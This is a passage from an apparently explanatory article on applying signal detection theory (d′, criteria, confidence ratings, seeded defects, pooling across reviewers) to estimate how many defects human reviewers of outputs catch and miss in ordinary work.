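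Seeding defects at a very low rate avoids most of the distortion but makes the measurement slow. Adding one defect per 1,000 ordinary outputs raises prevalence only from 1% to 1.1%, but a reviewer would have to check 50,000 outputs to see 50 seeded defects.

### Predicting the hit rate in ordinary work

A quicker approach is to measure d′ in a test with many defects and the false-alarm rate, F, in ordinary work. If d′ is the same in both, the hit rate in ordinary work is Φ(d′ + z(F)).

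Suppose the reviewer with a d′ of 2.12 then checks 10,000 ordinary outputs and flags 300, of which investigation confirms 56 as defects and 244 as false alarms. If defects are rare, nearly all of the 10,000 outputs are sound, so the false-alarm rate is about 2.5% regardless of how many defects the reviewer missed. The predicted hit rate is Φ(2.12 − 1.97), or 56%, compared with 80% in the test.

The prediction also gives an estimate of how many defects escaped. If the 56 correct flags are 56% of the defects, there were about 100 defects, and 44 escaped. But the test's interval for d′, 1.7 to 2.6, corresponds to hit rates from 38% to 73%, which would mean that roughly 90 to 20 defects escaped.

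The assumption that d′ stays the same is a bigger worry than sampling error. The following explanations all fit the test results and the 2.5% false-alarm rate in ordinary work.

| What is different in ordinary work | Hit rate in ordinary work |
|---|---|
| Stricter criterion, with equal variances | 56% |
| Stricter criterion, with evidence twice as spread out for defective outputs | 69% |
| Stricter criterion, and d′ is 0.4 lower because defects are rare | 40% |
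| Stricter criterion, and real defects are subtler than seeded ones (d′ of 1.5) | 32% |
| Same criterion, but three quarters of outputs pass unread | 20% |

Radiologists who read the same mammograms in a clinic and in a test provide a rough check on the method. Given their d′ of 1.8 in the test and their false-alarm rate of 20% in the clinic, they should have caught 83% of the cancers in the clinic, but they caught 70%. Chance could explain the gap, but an overestimate should worry an organisation because its reviewers would miss more defects than it expects.

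Heavy lapsing is the easiest of these problems to detect, because a few blatant defects placed sparsely in ordinary work will reveal it. A reviewer who leaves three quarters of outputs unread will miss about 15 of 20 such defects.

### Using confidence ratings

Confidence ratings can check the assumption of equal variances. Suppose the reviewer in the test rated each output "certainly defective", "probably defective", "slightly doubtful" or "sound", and the first two ratings counted as flags. The table gives d′ at each cut-off and d_a, which allows for unequal variances and is calculated here with a slope of 0.5.

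| Ratings counted as flags | Defects flagged (of 50) | Sound outputs flagged (of 200) | d′ | d_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly defective | 35 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Certainly or probably defective | 40 | 20 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Anything but sound | 44 | 50 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

Under the equal-variance model, d′ would be about the same in every row. Here d′ falls steadily while d_a does not, so the evidence seems to be about twice as spread out for defective outputs as for correct ones. The organisation should therefore use d_a to compare hours or reviewers. The slope estimated from only 50 defects is rough, so it is better to combine several tests before relying on it.

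The ratings also improve the prediction for ordinary work. When only "certainly defective" counts as a flag, the false-alarm rate is 2.5%, the same as in ordinary work, and the hit rate is 70%. The organisation can read this hit rate from the table without assuming anything about the shape of the two distributions. It must assume, however, that a reviewer who flags less readily in ordinary work still flags the outputs they would have called certainly defective in the test.

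The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science recommends the area under the ROC curve as a largely model-free measure of sensitivity. This measure works well for comparing reviewers, but it does not give the hit rate at the false-alarm rate an organisation can tolerate.

### When the known outputs mislead

#### Seeded defects that are too easy

Seeded defects are often easier to find than real ones. People who invent defects tend to think of familiar kinds, and a collection of past defects contains only those somebody eventually noticed. Defects that passed review and caused trouble later are a better source of seeds, because at least one reviewer missed them.

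Later failures can also show that the seeded defects were too easy. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record whether each defect was found during review, after review or in production. In the example above, the test predicted 44 escaped defects. If 70 later surfaced from the same 10,000 outputs, the reviewer caught at most 56 out of 126, or 44%, rather than the predicted 56%. Few later failures would not show that the seeded defects were hard enough, because the escaped defects may not have caused visible trouble yet.

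#### Sound outputs with unnoticed defects

A supposedly sound output may contain an unnoticed defect, and if the reviewer finds it, the test records a false alarm. This lowers the measured d′ most for reviewers who rarely flag sound outputs. Suppose 6 of the 200 "sound" outputs are defective. For the reviewer who flags 10% of sound outputs, the measured d′ falls only from 2.12 to about 2.0. For a stricter reviewer, with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, it falls from 2.6 to 2.2.

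The remedy is to have an expert examine every flagged "sound" output before counting it as a false alarm. Mixing in some unflagged outputs, without telling the expert which are which, keeps the expert from deferring to the reviewer.

#### Reviewers who recognise the test

Pistillo and colleagues warn that seeded tests probably overstate real detection, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. A reviewer may also recognise seeded defects from an odd writing style, an edit in an unusual place or a colleague's description. If the reviewer would normally catch 60% of the defects but recognises a quarter of them as planted and flags all of those, the measured hit rate is 70%. If the false-alarm rate stays the same, this raises d′ by about 0.27.

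To find out whether seeded defects are recognisable, the organisation can mix them with real defects and ask people outside the test to guess which were seeded. It can also make harmless edits to some of the sound outputs, so that signs of editing do not reveal the defects. It can stop using a defect once reviewers have seen it.

### Combining reviewers

One reviewer may see too few seeded defects for a useful estimate. Adding up all the reviewers' hits and false alarms to calculate a single d′ provides more data, but it usually underestimates sensitivity if the reviewers have different criteria.

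| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Reviewer B | 50% | 2.3% | 2.0 | 1 |
| Both together | 67% | 9.1% | 1.8 | 0.4 |

With criteria of −1 and 1, the combined d′ would be only 1.3. Differences in criterion can also create an apparent decline in sensitivity. If both reviewers began the day with a criterion of 0 and only B became stricter, the combined d′ would fall from 2.0 to 1.8 although neither had become less sensitive. Combining one reviewer's results across hours or sessions causes the same error if their criterion changed during that time.

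An alternative is to calculate d′ for each reviewer and average the results, but this has its own bias when each reviewer sees few known outputs. For people with a true d′ of 3 who judge 8 items of each kind, Miller calculated an average measured d′ of 2.6 with the common correction for extreme rates. *Calculating Estimates of Sensitivity from Group Data* (Hautus, 1997) examines when each of the two methods is less biased. A multilevel model is often better than either. It estimates a separate d′ and c for every reviewer but uses the whole group's results to stabilize the estimates for reviewers with little data.

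Adding more seeded defects does not remove the uncertainty that comes from testing only a few reviewers. If reviewers' true d′ values have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average d′ of five reviewers has a standard error of at least 0.22 as an estimate of the average for all reviewers, however many defects each of the five sees.
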